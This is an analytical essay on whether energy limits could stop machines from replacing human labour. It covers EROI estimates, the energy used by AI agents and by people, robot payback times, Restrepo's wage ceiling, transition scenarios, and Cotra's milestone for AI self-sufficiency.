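A 2014 review by Charles Hall of the State University of New York and two colleagues found low energy returns for solar panels, according to Greentech Media's *Examining the Limits of ‘Energy Return on Investment’*. Weissbach and colleagues had reported even lower returns in *Energy intensities, EROIs (energy returned on invested), and energy payback times* (2013). The World Nuclear Association, a nuclear industry group, lists Weissbach's figures in *Energy Return on Investment* beside its estimate for a nuclear plant that runs for 40 to 60 years.

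| Estimate | Gas | Nuclear | Wind | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weissbach and colleagues, 2013 | 28 | 75 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Hall and colleagues, 2014 | – | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| World Nuclear Association | – | 59–70 | – | – |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2022 | 10–12 | above 10 | 10 or more | 10 or more |

The fivefold disagreement over the EROI of nuclear power has little effect on the energy surplus, which is 93% at an EROI of 14 and 99% at 70. The disagreement over solar power matters more, because the surplus is 74% at an EROI of 3.8 and 90% at 10.

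The age of the estimates explains some of the difference, since solar technology has improved quickly. Some authors may also have favoured a particular conclusion. According to *A Review of the Past and Current State of EROI Data*, the few studies made since the 1980s were often "marked more by advocacy than objectivity".

### Where to draw the boundary

Researchers disagree about energy return on investment (EROI) mostly because they measure it at different stages. *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* (Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa, 2019) reports that published EROIs for oil, coal and gas are typically above 25. But these are measured at the well or the mine, while figures for solar and wind power are for finished electricity.

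Murphy and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary fuels that each deliver 100 units of energy. One takes 1 unit to extract and the other 4, so their EROIs at the mine are 100 and 25. If processing and delivery take another 9 units for each fuel, the EROIs fall to 10 and 7.7, and most of the difference disappears. For shale gas, the estimated EROI falls from 83 at the well to 5.2 at the point of use.

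The value given to electricity also changes the result. Murphy and colleagues count each unit of electricity as 3.3 units in their main comparison, because a grid that turns 30% of its fuel energy into electricity needs 3.3 units of fuel to make one unit. Without this adjustment, their figure for gas-fired electricity would be 3 to 3.6 instead of 10 to 12. The adjustment is reasonable when calculating a surplus, because the energy invested is measured as fuel and must be subtracted from an amount in the same unit. The adjustment shrinks as grids burn less fuel.

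Storage is the most contested item. Weissbach and colleagues included the energy needed for pumped storage in their estimates for solar and wind power, and Hall's review warned that the need for backup could lower wind's energy return in practice. Later work suggests a smaller effect. In *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way for improved integrated assessment* (Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues, 2023), the 22 co-authors, including Hall, agree that solar, wind and hydroelectric power often have a higher EROI at the point of use than electricity from fossil fuels, even with about eight hours of storage. A data centre running on solar power alone would need more storage than that to get through several cloudy days, so its EROI would be lower.

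*Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation of energy return on investment (EROI) to the motion, heat or light that people want from fuel. Engines waste much of their fuel's energy as heat, so the average EROI of fossil fuels falls from about 8.5 on delivery to 3.5 when measured as useful energy. Electric motors waste much less, so renewable electricity needs an EROI of only about 4.6 to provide the same useful surplus as the average mix of fossil fuels. The required EROI is 2.4 for road transport but 14.3 for low-temperature heating, where burning fuel wastes little.

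Aramendia and colleagues leave out the energy used to build fossil-fuel equipment, which makes the energy return of fossil fuels look higher than it is. The solar and wind estimates they use for comparison may also be too high, because studies that trace supply chains step by step cannot cover every step. One study found that a more complete method raised estimates of energy use by 13–33%. An increase of 33% would lower an EROI of 10 to 7.5, still well above 4.6.

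Whole electricity systems also seem to stay above the EROI at which net energy starts to fall steeply. Sahin, Solomon and colleagues (2024), in *Systemwide energy return on investment in a sustainable transition*, modelled nine paths to cleaner electricity up to 2050. The EROI stayed above about 10 in all of them, though it fell faster in faster transitions. For Australia, Lloyd-Hurwitz, Khandoker and Reedman (2025), in *A system-wide Energy Return on Investment (EROI) approach to Australia’s renewables transition*, estimate an EROI of 5 to 15, using two methods, one of which includes storage. An EROI of 10 leaves 90% of the energy for other uses, so the energy needed to produce energy is unlikely to stop machines from replacing people.

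### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long a source must run to deliver as much energy as it took to build:

> payback time = energy to build ÷ energy delivered per year

The World Nuclear Association estimates that a one-gigawatt reactor takes about 3.1 petajoules (million billion joules) to set up and delivers 27 petajoules a year. At full power, it therefore produces as much energy as its setup used in about six weeks, although building it takes four to five years.

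If construction were the only energy investment, a reactor that ran for 40 years would have an EROI of nearly 350. Including the energy used for fuel, operation, waste and dismantling lowers this to 59. Solar panels need most of their energy investment before they start generating, so payback time is a better guide to their EROI than to a reactor's. A panel with an EROI of 10 and an assumed life of 30 years takes about three years to generate as much energy as was invested in it.

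A source can therefore have a good EROI over its lifetime but still use more energy than it delivers at first. For this reason, Delannoy and colleagues expect a rapid expansion of renewable power to temporarily reduce the world's energy surplus. Energy payback time also limits how fast an energy system could grow by reinvesting its own output.

### A surplus that people maintain

*Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition* defines the energy system's own needs as the energy used to build, operate, maintain and dismantle power plants, mines and refineries, and to transport fuel and electricity. People do much of this work and supervise the rest, but the World Nuclear Association's list of inputs, from uranium mining to decommissioning, does not include their labour.

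Today's energy surplus therefore depends on people, who build, repair and replace the equipment that produces it. AI only uses the surplus. If people stopped this work, data centres would lose power when fuel ran out or equipment failed, however high the EROI had been.

People also maintain AI itself by labelling images, transcribing recordings and removing violent material so that models can learn from the results. *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines* (Banerjee and Hamza) cites an estimate that about 70,000 people did such work in India in 2021, many on short-term contracts.

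### Lohmann's argument that machines always need living labour

Larry Lohmann, a researcher at the British organisation The Corner House, thinks machines will always depend on human labour. His draft chapter *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology* (Lohmann, 2026), published in April, applies Karl Marx's distinction between living labour, the work people do now, and dead labour, the past work stored in machines. Lohmann identifies three features of living labour (animate movement, rhythms and rules) and rejects the claim that larger models could lead to artificial general intelligence.

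His wider case can be put in three steps:

1. A machine is stored human work, and it produces value for its owner only by reorganising and speeding up the work of living people.
2. Living work depends on abilities that stored work lacks. Lohmann (2023), in *The World Ecology of Living Labour*, describes it as action in a "space of reasons", where people can justify what they say and do. Such abilities take a long time to evolve in a species and to develop in a person.
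3. More energy and more chips cannot supply these abilities, so machines will always rest on living labour.

Larry Lohmann says in an interview with bianet that AI cannot replace human labour because "capital needs both" kinds of labour. He adds that trying to reproduce billions of years of evolution with processors would eventually use up all the available energy in the universe.

The best reply is that Lohmann combines a claim about profit with a claim about physical work. Even if Marx was right that capitalists need workers to make a profit, it doesn't follow that only a worker can replace a pump. A repair machine would have to find the fault, fit the part and test the result. It would have to justify its actions only if the job involved persuading or answering to people. Engineers also don't have to repeat evolution to reproduce one of its results.

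Some writers on the left dispute even the claim about profit. In their book *Exocapitalism*, which e-flux reviewed, Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo argue that capital has no necessary relation to labour and could exist "in silicon" as well as in human form. Their claim is also theoretical and doesn't show that machines can do the work.

Lohmann is right that machines currently depend on hidden human labour. A power station with no staff would still depend on people if they mined its fuel, made its spare parts and trained the models that ran it. Whether that dependence could end is a practical question about how many hours of human work remain, whether machines can do that work and how much energy they would use.

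### Four thresholds

Neither net energy research nor the AI debate appears to have an accepted definition of an "energetic threshold" at which machines stop needing people. The nearest idea is the minimum energy return on investment (EROI) for a modern society. Estimates usually fall between 3 and 10, and the World Nuclear Association uses about 7, but Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues call the concept "problematic and poorly quantified". It also concerns how much surplus energy a human society needs, whether people or machines do the work. "Energetic threshold" could refer to at least four different thresholds. The examples below use invented or rounded figures.

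**Energy parity** is the point at which a machine uses no more energy than a person to do the same task. Suppose a sewing robot reaches parity by working as fast as a person and using 0.1 kilowatt-hours an hour, about as much as a human body. If it costs $100,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, it still costs at least $10 an hour, so a factory that pays workers $3 an hour has no reason to buy it. The comparison also depends on which energy is counted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a fair comparison should include the food a person eats over 20 years of growing up. Banerjee and Hamza object to judging people and servers by the same measure of efficiency at all.

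**Cost parity** is the point at which a machine does a task for no more money than a person. An excavator that burns 15 litres of diesel an hour uses about 150 kilowatt-hours of energy in that hour. If it does the work of 50 people with shovels, their bodies would use about 5 kilowatt-hours in the same time. Builders still choose the excavator because the diesel costs far less than 50 people's wages.

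Machines can also lose cost parity with human workers if energy becomes more valuable. In *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*, Poleg argues that companies and armies would always have better uses for scarce energy than simple tasks that people can do. That is plausible while energy and chips are scarce, but much less so if both become plentiful.

**A machine-maintained surplus** exists when machines do all the work an energy system needs and run on its output. For example, robots might operate and repair a remote solar farm using a fifth of its electricity. They might still use more energy than a human crew and cost ten times as much, so they would have reached neither kind of parity. They would also still depend on people if people made their chips and motors.

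**Self-sufficiency** requires machines to make everything they need, including their own replacements, so that they could continue if every human were gone. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed this as a milestone for AI. Self-sufficient machines could be slow, wasteful and far more expensive than people. They would have to meet the previous threshold for their own energy supply, which they would maintain themselves, but the rest of the world's power plants could still rely on human crews.

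### The condition for a machine-maintained surplus

The third threshold can be written as an energy budget:

> S > H × e + B

S is the yearly energy surplus, H the hours of human labour that the system needs each year, e the energy a machine uses to do the equivalent of one human hour, and B the yearly energy to build and replace the machines. Rearranging gives the most energy a machine can use per hour of equivalent work:

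> e < (S − B) ÷ H

The result depends heavily on which workers the system includes. The table compares one nuclear power station with the whole world economy, with B set to zero for now. The station's output and its 1.7% energy input come from the World Nuclear Association. The world figure is rounded from Lars Schernikau's estimate of about 170,000 terawatt-hours in *The Problem with the “Primary Energy Fallacy”*, republished by Heins. The labour hours are rough assumptions, and the other figures are calculated from these inputs.

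| Yearly quantity | One-gigawatt nuclear station | World economy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7.5 terawatt-hours of electricity | about 600 exajoules, or 167,000 terawatt-hours, mostly as fuel |
| Energy after the source's own needs | 7.4 terawatt-hours | not subtracted |
| Workers | 700 | 3.5 billion |
| Hours, at 2,000 per worker | 1.4 million | 7 trillion |
| **Energy per hour of work** | **about 5,300 kilowatt-hours** | **about 24 kilowatt-hours** |
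| H100 chips this could run, at 1.4 kilowatts each | about 3,800 | 17 |

The power station easily passes the test. Even with five times as many staff, it would have more than 1,000 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work. Nuclear stations have had a surplus of this size for decades, and a lack of energy is not the reason people still run them.

The world economy has about 220 times less energy per hour of work than the station does. The station's 700 workers do only a small part of the labour behind its electricity. Others mine uranium, forge turbine parts, make control chips, and grow food for all these workers. Including them in the count adds all their hours, but most of their workplaces produce no energy.

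The right boundary for a machine-maintained surplus lies somewhere between the two. It would include everyone whose work the energy system and its machines need, but not hairdressers or most teachers. If this essential work took a tenth of the world's working hours and could use a tenth of its energy, the result would again be 24 kilowatt-hours. If it took a hundredth of the hours and could still use a tenth of the energy, the result would be 240. Nobody seems to have measured what share of working hours the essential work takes, so the condition gives only a wide range.

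### What the sum leaves out

Most of the world's 24 kilowatt-hours is fuel, and turning it into electricity at 45% efficiency, the average Schernikau assumes for power plants, would leave about 11. The energy system itself would use roughly 12% of that at Aramendia and colleagues' EROI of 8.5, leaving 9.5. Furnaces, vehicles and buildings already use nearly all of this. If they kept 90%, machines would have just under 1 kilowatt-hour for each hour of human work they replaced, too little to run one H100 with its overhead.

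That might still be enough for some office work, since the IEA estimates that chips use about 50 watt-hours on an agentic task. The margin would be much smaller for heavy physical work. If people wanted machines to do every job and also wanted to keep their present comforts, they would therefore probably need to produce more energy or use it more efficiently.

The energy needed to build the machines matters mainly when the energy budget is small. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 kilowatt-hours to make and does the equivalent of 20,000 hours of human work before it needs replacing. Building it adds 0.5 kilowatt-hours per hour of work, which is trivial for the power station but would use up half of the last kilowatt-hour in the world calculation.

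Machines also need repairs, which add to the work. If each hour of machine work requires m hours of maintenance, and machines do the maintenance too, the total becomes

> total hours = H ÷ (1 − m)

With six minutes of maintenance per hour, m is 0.1 and the total rises by 11%. With 30 minutes it doubles, and with 54 minutes it is ten times as large. If m reached 1, the machines would spend all their time repairing one another, however much energy they had. This is the same curve as the net energy cliff, with labour in place of energy.

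A yearly total also doesn't show when and where the energy is available. Robots that repair a power line can't draw electricity from it while it is down, so they need charged batteries or another supply. And the condition assumes that machines can do all of the work. If even one essential repair needs a person, the system still depends on human labour, however large its energy surplus.

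## Human and machine work compared in energy and in money

An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of just under 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. But the person's housing, transport and food production also use energy. Whether a machine has reached energy parity with a person depends mostly on how much of this energy counts as part of the person's work.

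### Brain, body and way of life

Hunner (2026) puts US electricity generation, which excludes petrol and heating fuel, at 12,712 kilowatt-hours per person per year, an average of 1.45 kilowatts. The world's total energy use is about 167,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.3 kilowatts for each of 8.2 billion people. That total includes the energy used to grow and cook food. If growing and cooking food takes ten times the energy in the food itself (an assumed figure for a rich country), one person's food needs about 1 kilowatt.

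| What counts | Average power | Energy per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 watts | 0.02 kilowatt-hours |
| Body, during the work | 100 watts | 0.1 kilowatt-hours |
| Body, all year, divided by 2,000 working hours | 100 watts | 0.44 kilowatt-hours |
| Whole way of life, world average | 2,300 watts | 24 kilowatt-hours |

The last figure is so high because people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, and their work also supports children and pensioners. The largest figure is 1,200 times the smallest, so an author can make either humans or machines look more efficient by choosing what to count.

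The brain is the right comparison for an engineer who wants to know how efficient a chip could become. The energy that supports people's whole way of life is relevant to a world in which machines replaced people altogether. A company that wants to know whether automating a task would save energy today needs to count, on the human side, only the energy that the work adds, such as a laptop's 50 watts or the fuel for a commute, because people who stop doing the task still eat and heat their homes.

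### Energy for AI work

The energy used to produce a short chatbot answer is now fairly well known. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them all to include the server and the building's cooling and power losses. Its reference value for a short answer is 0.34 watt-hours, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. Five estimates for the standard ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a typical large system, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. One is Google's measurement on its own machines, one is a figure that OpenAI gave without describing its method, and three are modelled. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, models a median of 0.31 watt-hours.

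Harder requests use far more energy. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that a short prompt to GPT-4o uses 0.42 watt-hours, while a long prompt to o3, a model that reasons before it answers, uses 39.

Estimates for coding agents are much less certain. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, calculated that his median Claude Code session used 41 watt-hours. He multiplied the token counts in his logs by an energy per token, which he derived from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, using Anthropic's prices to divide the energy between reading and writing. Zeke Hausfather, the Claude Code user in Skeptical Science's article, applied a similar method to 1,138 prompts and got about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 600 per median session.

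Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from how Couch and Hausfather use their agents. Couch's median session used about 590,000 tokens and Hausfather's around ten million. Both estimates also depend on a guess about how much energy an agent uses to reread its earlier work. Rereading made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens, and he assumed that it took 10% as much energy per token as reading new text. Assumptions from 1% to 25% give estimates from 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt.

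*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the energy an AI agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agent was based on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers read the energy counters in the chips ten times a second and the server's own power sensors once a second. The server drew 1,406 watts on average and used 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, per task. At that power, a task took about 35 minutes. The AI chips accounted for only 56% of the energy, so metering them alone would have missed almost half.

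This figure is probably high for a commercial service, because the agent had the server to itself and the AI chips were often nearly idle while the agent ran tests. The server used 63 times as much energy per output token running the agent as it did handling many chat requests together. A cloud company could reduce that difference by running many agents on each server, but some of it would remain because agents also have to reread long histories.

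A robot's energy use depends on its size, its motors and the chips that control it. Suppose a humanoid robot draws 500 watts and needs an H100 to itself, which draws 1.4 kilowatts with overhead. An hour of its work would take 1.9 kilowatt-hours, 19 times as much as a human body uses. If ten robots shared the chip, each would use about 0.64 kilowatt-hours per hour. These figures are assumed, and a robot that lifts heavy loads would need more.

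### One software repair, done both ways

Energy per attempt is a poor guide to the energy of finished work, because some attempts fail. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, charge the failures to the successes:

> energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p) ÷ p

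Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. When p is 50%, the energy used per success includes that of one failed attempt, and when p is 25%, it includes that of three. Abkin and colleagues ran agents on compressed models that stored most parameters in 4 bits instead of 8. The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per output token on average. But on some everyday tasks they used a median of 66% more energy per completed task, because the agents made more mistakes and reran tests that had already passed.

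Suppose a programmer takes an hour to fix a bug. An AI agent succeeds on 70% of attempts, and failed attempts use as much energy as successful ones. A person spends ten minutes checking each attempt and catches every failure. On average, each successful repair takes 1.43 attempts and 14 minutes of checking. The low estimate of AI energy use below uses Couch's 41 watt-hours per attempt. The high estimate uses Luo and colleagues' 830 watt-hours, plus 20% for the building.

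| What counts for the person | Programmer alone | AI with checking, low | AI with checking, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.02 kilowatt-hours | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| Body | 0.10 kilowatt-hours | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Whole way of life | 24 kilowatt-hours | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The programmer uses less energy than the AI if only the brain's energy is counted, but more if the count covers the programmer's whole way of life. If it covers the body, the result depends on which estimate of the AI's energy use is right. In the last row, the human checker accounts for most of the energy attributed to the AI.

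Automating the repair would increase total energy use, which the table doesn't show. The agent uses between 0.06 and 1.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while switching off the programmer's laptop for 46 minutes saves about 0.04. The increase is small at the low estimate, but it could be substantial on a large scale. Bahi calculates that serving a billion people who each gave an agent ten tasks and asked twenty short questions each day would take 63 gigawatts. That is close to the average power that Gartner, a research firm, expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2026.

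### Published comparisons and their weak points

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, found that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent per page of text than human writers. The comparison assigns the writer a share of an ordinary person's yearly emissions, so it counts emissions from their whole way of life, not just from writing. A company that replaced a writer with AI would not remove those emissions unless the writer also consumed less. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out job losses and the rebound effect.

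*More than MACs* (2025) uses the strictest boundary, counting only the brain's energy on the human side. At 20 watts and 200 spoken words a minute, a brain uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on recent Nvidia chips still used significantly less, with each word counted as two tokens.

The result depends heavily on how operators run the model. With the same two tokens per word, Luo and colleagues' server used about 1.8 joules per word when it answered many people at once, 60 when it solved mathematics problems one at a time and 117 when it ran the coding agent. The benchmark behind *More than MACs* measures only the AI chips, so its figures are too low for a whole server. But people produce words more slowly when they write carefully than when they talk. At an assumed rate of 300 words an hour, a writer's brain uses 240 joules per word.

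These comparisons leave out training, but including it changes them little because it raises the energy figures for people and AI by about the same factor. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* cites a study in which training one model took as much energy as five cars use in their lifetimes. People need training too, as Sam Altman has pointed out. Twenty years of growing up at 100 watts takes 17,500 kilowatt-hours. Spread over 80,000 working hours, this adds 0.22 kilowatt-hours to the 0.1 that the body uses in each hour of work, roughly tripling it. Training and experiments used about two thirds of AI's power in 2025, so including them roughly triples the AI figure as well.

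### Why cost parity usually comes first

In rich countries a machine can reach cost parity with a human worker long before energy parity, because energy is cheap compared with labour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hourly wage of $30 buys 300 kilowatt-hours, which is 3,000 times what a human body uses in an hour. A machine could use that much energy to do an hour of human work, and its electricity would cost no more than the wage.

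Couch used an estimated 1,300 watt-hours and spent $15–20 on a typical day, so a 41-watt-hour session costs roughly 55 cents. If a programmer costs $60 an hour, the software repair costs $60 by hand and about $15 with the agent, nearly all of it for checking. The agent stays cheaper unless its success rate falls below about 18% or each check takes more than about 41 minutes. Electricity accounts for less than 2% of what Couch paid, even at the $200 per megawatt-hour of on-site gas. Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost of computing, because the price Couch paid also has to cover training, staff and profit.

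Cost parity comes after energy parity when the machine is frugal but expensive, or when wages are very low.

### The robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a simple example of cost parity for physical work. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. His example leaves out running costs and assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. A fuller formula is

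> weeks to pay back = price ÷ [hours per week × (speed × wage − running cost per hour)]

where speed is the robot's pace relative to a person's.

| Change to Binder's example | Weeks to pay back |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Running costs of $5 an hour for chips, electricity, repairs and supervision | 7 |
| Half human speed | 12 |
| Price of $100,000, including installation | 20 |
| Work for only one 40-hour shift a week | 25 |
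| All four of these changes | 250 |
| Labour at $5 an hour, with no other change | 36 |

No single change makes the robot a bad investment, but all four together stretch the payback to almost five years, or 10,000 hours of work, and the robot might wear out first. If labour and running the robot each cost $5 an hour, it would never pay for itself. Factories that run day and night in rich countries would therefore probably buy such robots long before small workshops or employers in poor countries did.

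The purchase price is plausible if manufacturers build robots in the numbers they now build cars. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

The most important assumption is that software can control the robot as well as a person could. Binder points out that remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have performed surgery, so the machinery can do skilled work when someone competent controls it. But his argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to it.

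The example also keeps the wage fixed at $30 an hour. If robots could do the job for $5 an hour, employers would have little reason to keep paying people six times as much.

### Restrepo's limit on wages

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, turns this point into a general theory. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two stated premises and an assumption about markets:

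1. **AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute.** For each job, some finite amount of compute replicates an hour of human work, though it may be too expensive to use. Physical work also needs energy to run machines. For work such as therapy, Restrepo argues that a very large amount of compute could make up for the missing human touch.
2. **Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without bound.**
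3. **Markets are competitive.** Workers and chips each earn what they add to output.

Hiring a person for an hour then saves the compute that would have done the same work, and an employer will pay no more than that compute is worth:

> highest possible wage = price of a chip-hour × chip-hours needed to replicate an hour of work

Suppose a machine needs 10 chip-hours to do what a person does in an hour, and a chip rents for $2 an hour, a little above the cost of hardware and electricity. The wage for that work can't stay above $20 an hour. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, and better software cuts the chip-hours needed by two thirds every year, that limit falls by about 74% a year.

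| Year | Rent per chip-hour | Chip-hours per human hour | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | 10 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $1.54 | 3.3 | $5.13 |
| 2 | $1.18 | 1.1 | $1.31 |
| 3 | $0.91 | 0.37 | $0.34 |

Even if scarcity pushed the rent up to $20, the limit in the third year would be only $7.41.

The limit doesn't fall to zero in Restrepo's theory. The compute needed for each job eventually stops falling, and because compute can always produce something useful, its price in terms of goods settles above zero. He also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so in a competitive economy their pay would never fall below what they could make there. A wage of a few dollars might also buy more than it does today if AI made goods much cheaper.

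Labour's share of total income would still shrink towards zero, because compute grows while the number of people hardly does. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. About 0.8 billion people are at work at any moment, so matching them would take 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP per second. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If that total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the people at work in 6 to 11 years.

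Energy makes that growth doubtful. At peak speed, H100s would need 5.7 terawatts to reach the lower figure, nearly a third of all the energy the world uses. The higher figure would take about 30 times the world's energy use. With the best conventional chips that physics seems to allow, these requirements would fall to about 28 gigawatts and 2.8 terawatts. Compute could therefore outgrow human labour with a limited energy supply, but probably not with today's chips. The brain estimates are a rough guide, since AI might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

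Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, so AI eventually does all of it. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, can stay the same size while the economy grows, so some of it may remain entirely human. These jobs would not necessarily pay well, because employers would replace hospitality staff with compute if wages rose above the cost of doing so.

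### The argument from comparative advantage

Many economists would expect people to keep working even if AI were better at everything. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries gain from trade even if one makes every product more efficiently, because its workers can't make everything at once. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss this idea and suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of it. A chip that does bookkeeping can't do medical research at the same time. If research is worth much more, the chip should do research and a person should keep the books.

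The example below uses invented numbers. Companies have three uses for compute, each of which can use up to 1,000 chip-hours a day. Replicating an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 2 chip-hours.

| Compute available per day | Best use still short of compute | Value of an extra chip-hour | Highest wage for a bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 chip-hours | medical research | $100 | $200 |
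| 1,000–2,000 | software | $20 | $40 |
| 2,000–3,000 | customer service | $5 | $10 |

This is Restrepo's formula again, with a price for compute that depends on how scarce it is, so the two arguments don't really conflict. Comparative advantage implies that some work will remain worth giving to people, and how much that work pays depends on whether valuable uses for compute grow faster than the supply of compute. They seemed to in 2026, since chip rents rose by about 30% early in the year. But high chip prices support wages only if AI still needs many chips to do the job, and better software keeps reducing the number needed.

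Restrepo adds that complete specialisation couldn't last in bottleneck work. If AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half, the output of AI's half would keep growing while that of the human half stayed the same. The human tasks would then hold back the economy, and companies would gain by moving some compute into them. In Ricardo's example, only one of the two countries has to specialise. A large enough country makes both products and sets their relative price, and AI would be in that position.

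### When people and machines need the same land and energy

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a wage that covers food and housing. Restrepo's proof that total wages rise assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, people in a zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for it.

Suppose a hectare of solar panels produces 100 kilowatts on average. That could run 71 H100s, which would supply about 626,000 chip-hours a year. If 10 chip-hours do the work of one human hour, that equals 62,600 hours of human work. If the same hectare were farmland that fed five people, and each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would do 10,000 hours of work, so a landowner who cared only about output would choose the panels.

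Land isn't the scarce input today. Chips for that hectare would cost nearly $1 million a year, far more than any farmland rents for. Solar panels on just over a million hectares, far less than a thousandth of the world's farmland, could produce 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, about what data centres are expected to use in 2030. Competition for electricity is more immediate, since data centres have already raised prices in some places. It would become severe if machines did a large share of the world's work before energy supply grew to match.

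Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise. But a landowner could gain while a tenant with only labour to sell became worse off. The tenant could lose more from lower wages and higher food prices than he saved on other goods that AI made cheaper. For people with no land, shares or chips, the outcome would depend on taxes and transfers. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as possibilities.

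### How wages could move along the way

Restrepo's main results describe where the economy ends up, but the transition could be disruptive. If compute is the scarce input, companies automate each job gradually, as compute becomes cheap enough, and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and software is the obstacle, companies automate a job as soon as AI can do it, and wages in that job can drop suddenly. The chip shortage of 2026 suggests that automation will be gradual for now.

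Korinek and Suh simulate four paths in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and are less optimistic about the transition. In their model, automation tends to lower wages, while investment in equipment for the tasks that people still do raises them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, calls this a race between automation and investment.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
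|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | slow and steady | grow along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks at once, then slow | collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

Wages can therefore collapse while people still do some of the work. In the last scenario, many workers suddenly compete for the remaining tasks, and there isn't enough equipment for all of them. Wages recover once investment has caught up.

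This seems to contradict Restrepo's finding that total wages never fall below their old level. The difference probably comes from ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. In Restrepo's model, workers can go back to their old way of producing because they need only their skills. In Korinek and Suh's model, they also need capital, which investors may prefer to put into automated production. Binder, by contrast, thinks a rush to build robots and automated factories would at first raise demand for human builders and machinists, whose numbers might grow until the boom ended.

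Labour-market data from 2026 can't settle which of these paths is likely. They can show whether hiring or pay has fallen faster in jobs where people use AI heavily, but interest rates and earlier over-hiring can produce the same pattern. The wage limit applies only to jobs that AI can do from start to finish. Couch's agents cost $15–20 a day, a small fraction of a programmer's pay. If they could do all of a programmer's work, competition would push programmers' pay down towards that amount. Programmers still earn many times what their agents cost, most likely because AI can't yet do part of the job at any price, and neither theory predicts when that will change.

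## Whether machines could maintain themselves without people

Even a machine that costs less than any worker may need people to build and repair it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a test for whether AI had become self-sufficient. AI systems would pass if, after every human suddenly died, they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they already had.

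Cotra wanted a more concrete milestone than AGI because people had begun to argue over whether existing models already qualified as AGI. She thinks today's systems clearly have not reached her milestone.

### Ability, deployment and time

Cotra wants the milestone to depend on deployment as well as ability, so AI systems could have every skill it requires and still not reach it. Suppose AI could run a power station through robots, but utilities still employed human crews. If the crews died, the AI systems would have to build and deploy repair robots before the power failed. Cotra allows that they might improvise a solution.

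She expects the two to arrive close together, because AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate. She thinks regulation, culture and physical obstacles would delay this by a couple of years at most. That looks short for anything that needs a new power plant, since a gas turbine ordered now takes about five years to arrive. Replacing the crew of an existing plant requires only robots, so her estimate depends largely on how fast factories can make them.

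Without people, AI systems would find it easier to survive than to grow, at least for a while. To grow, they could at first run more copies of themselves on existing hardware by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more chips, and therefore more quartz, silicon, factories and power. To survive for decades, they would need the same industries on a smaller scale, because chips, robots and solar panels wear out. Over centuries, they would also have to replace exhausted materials and protect themselves from rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

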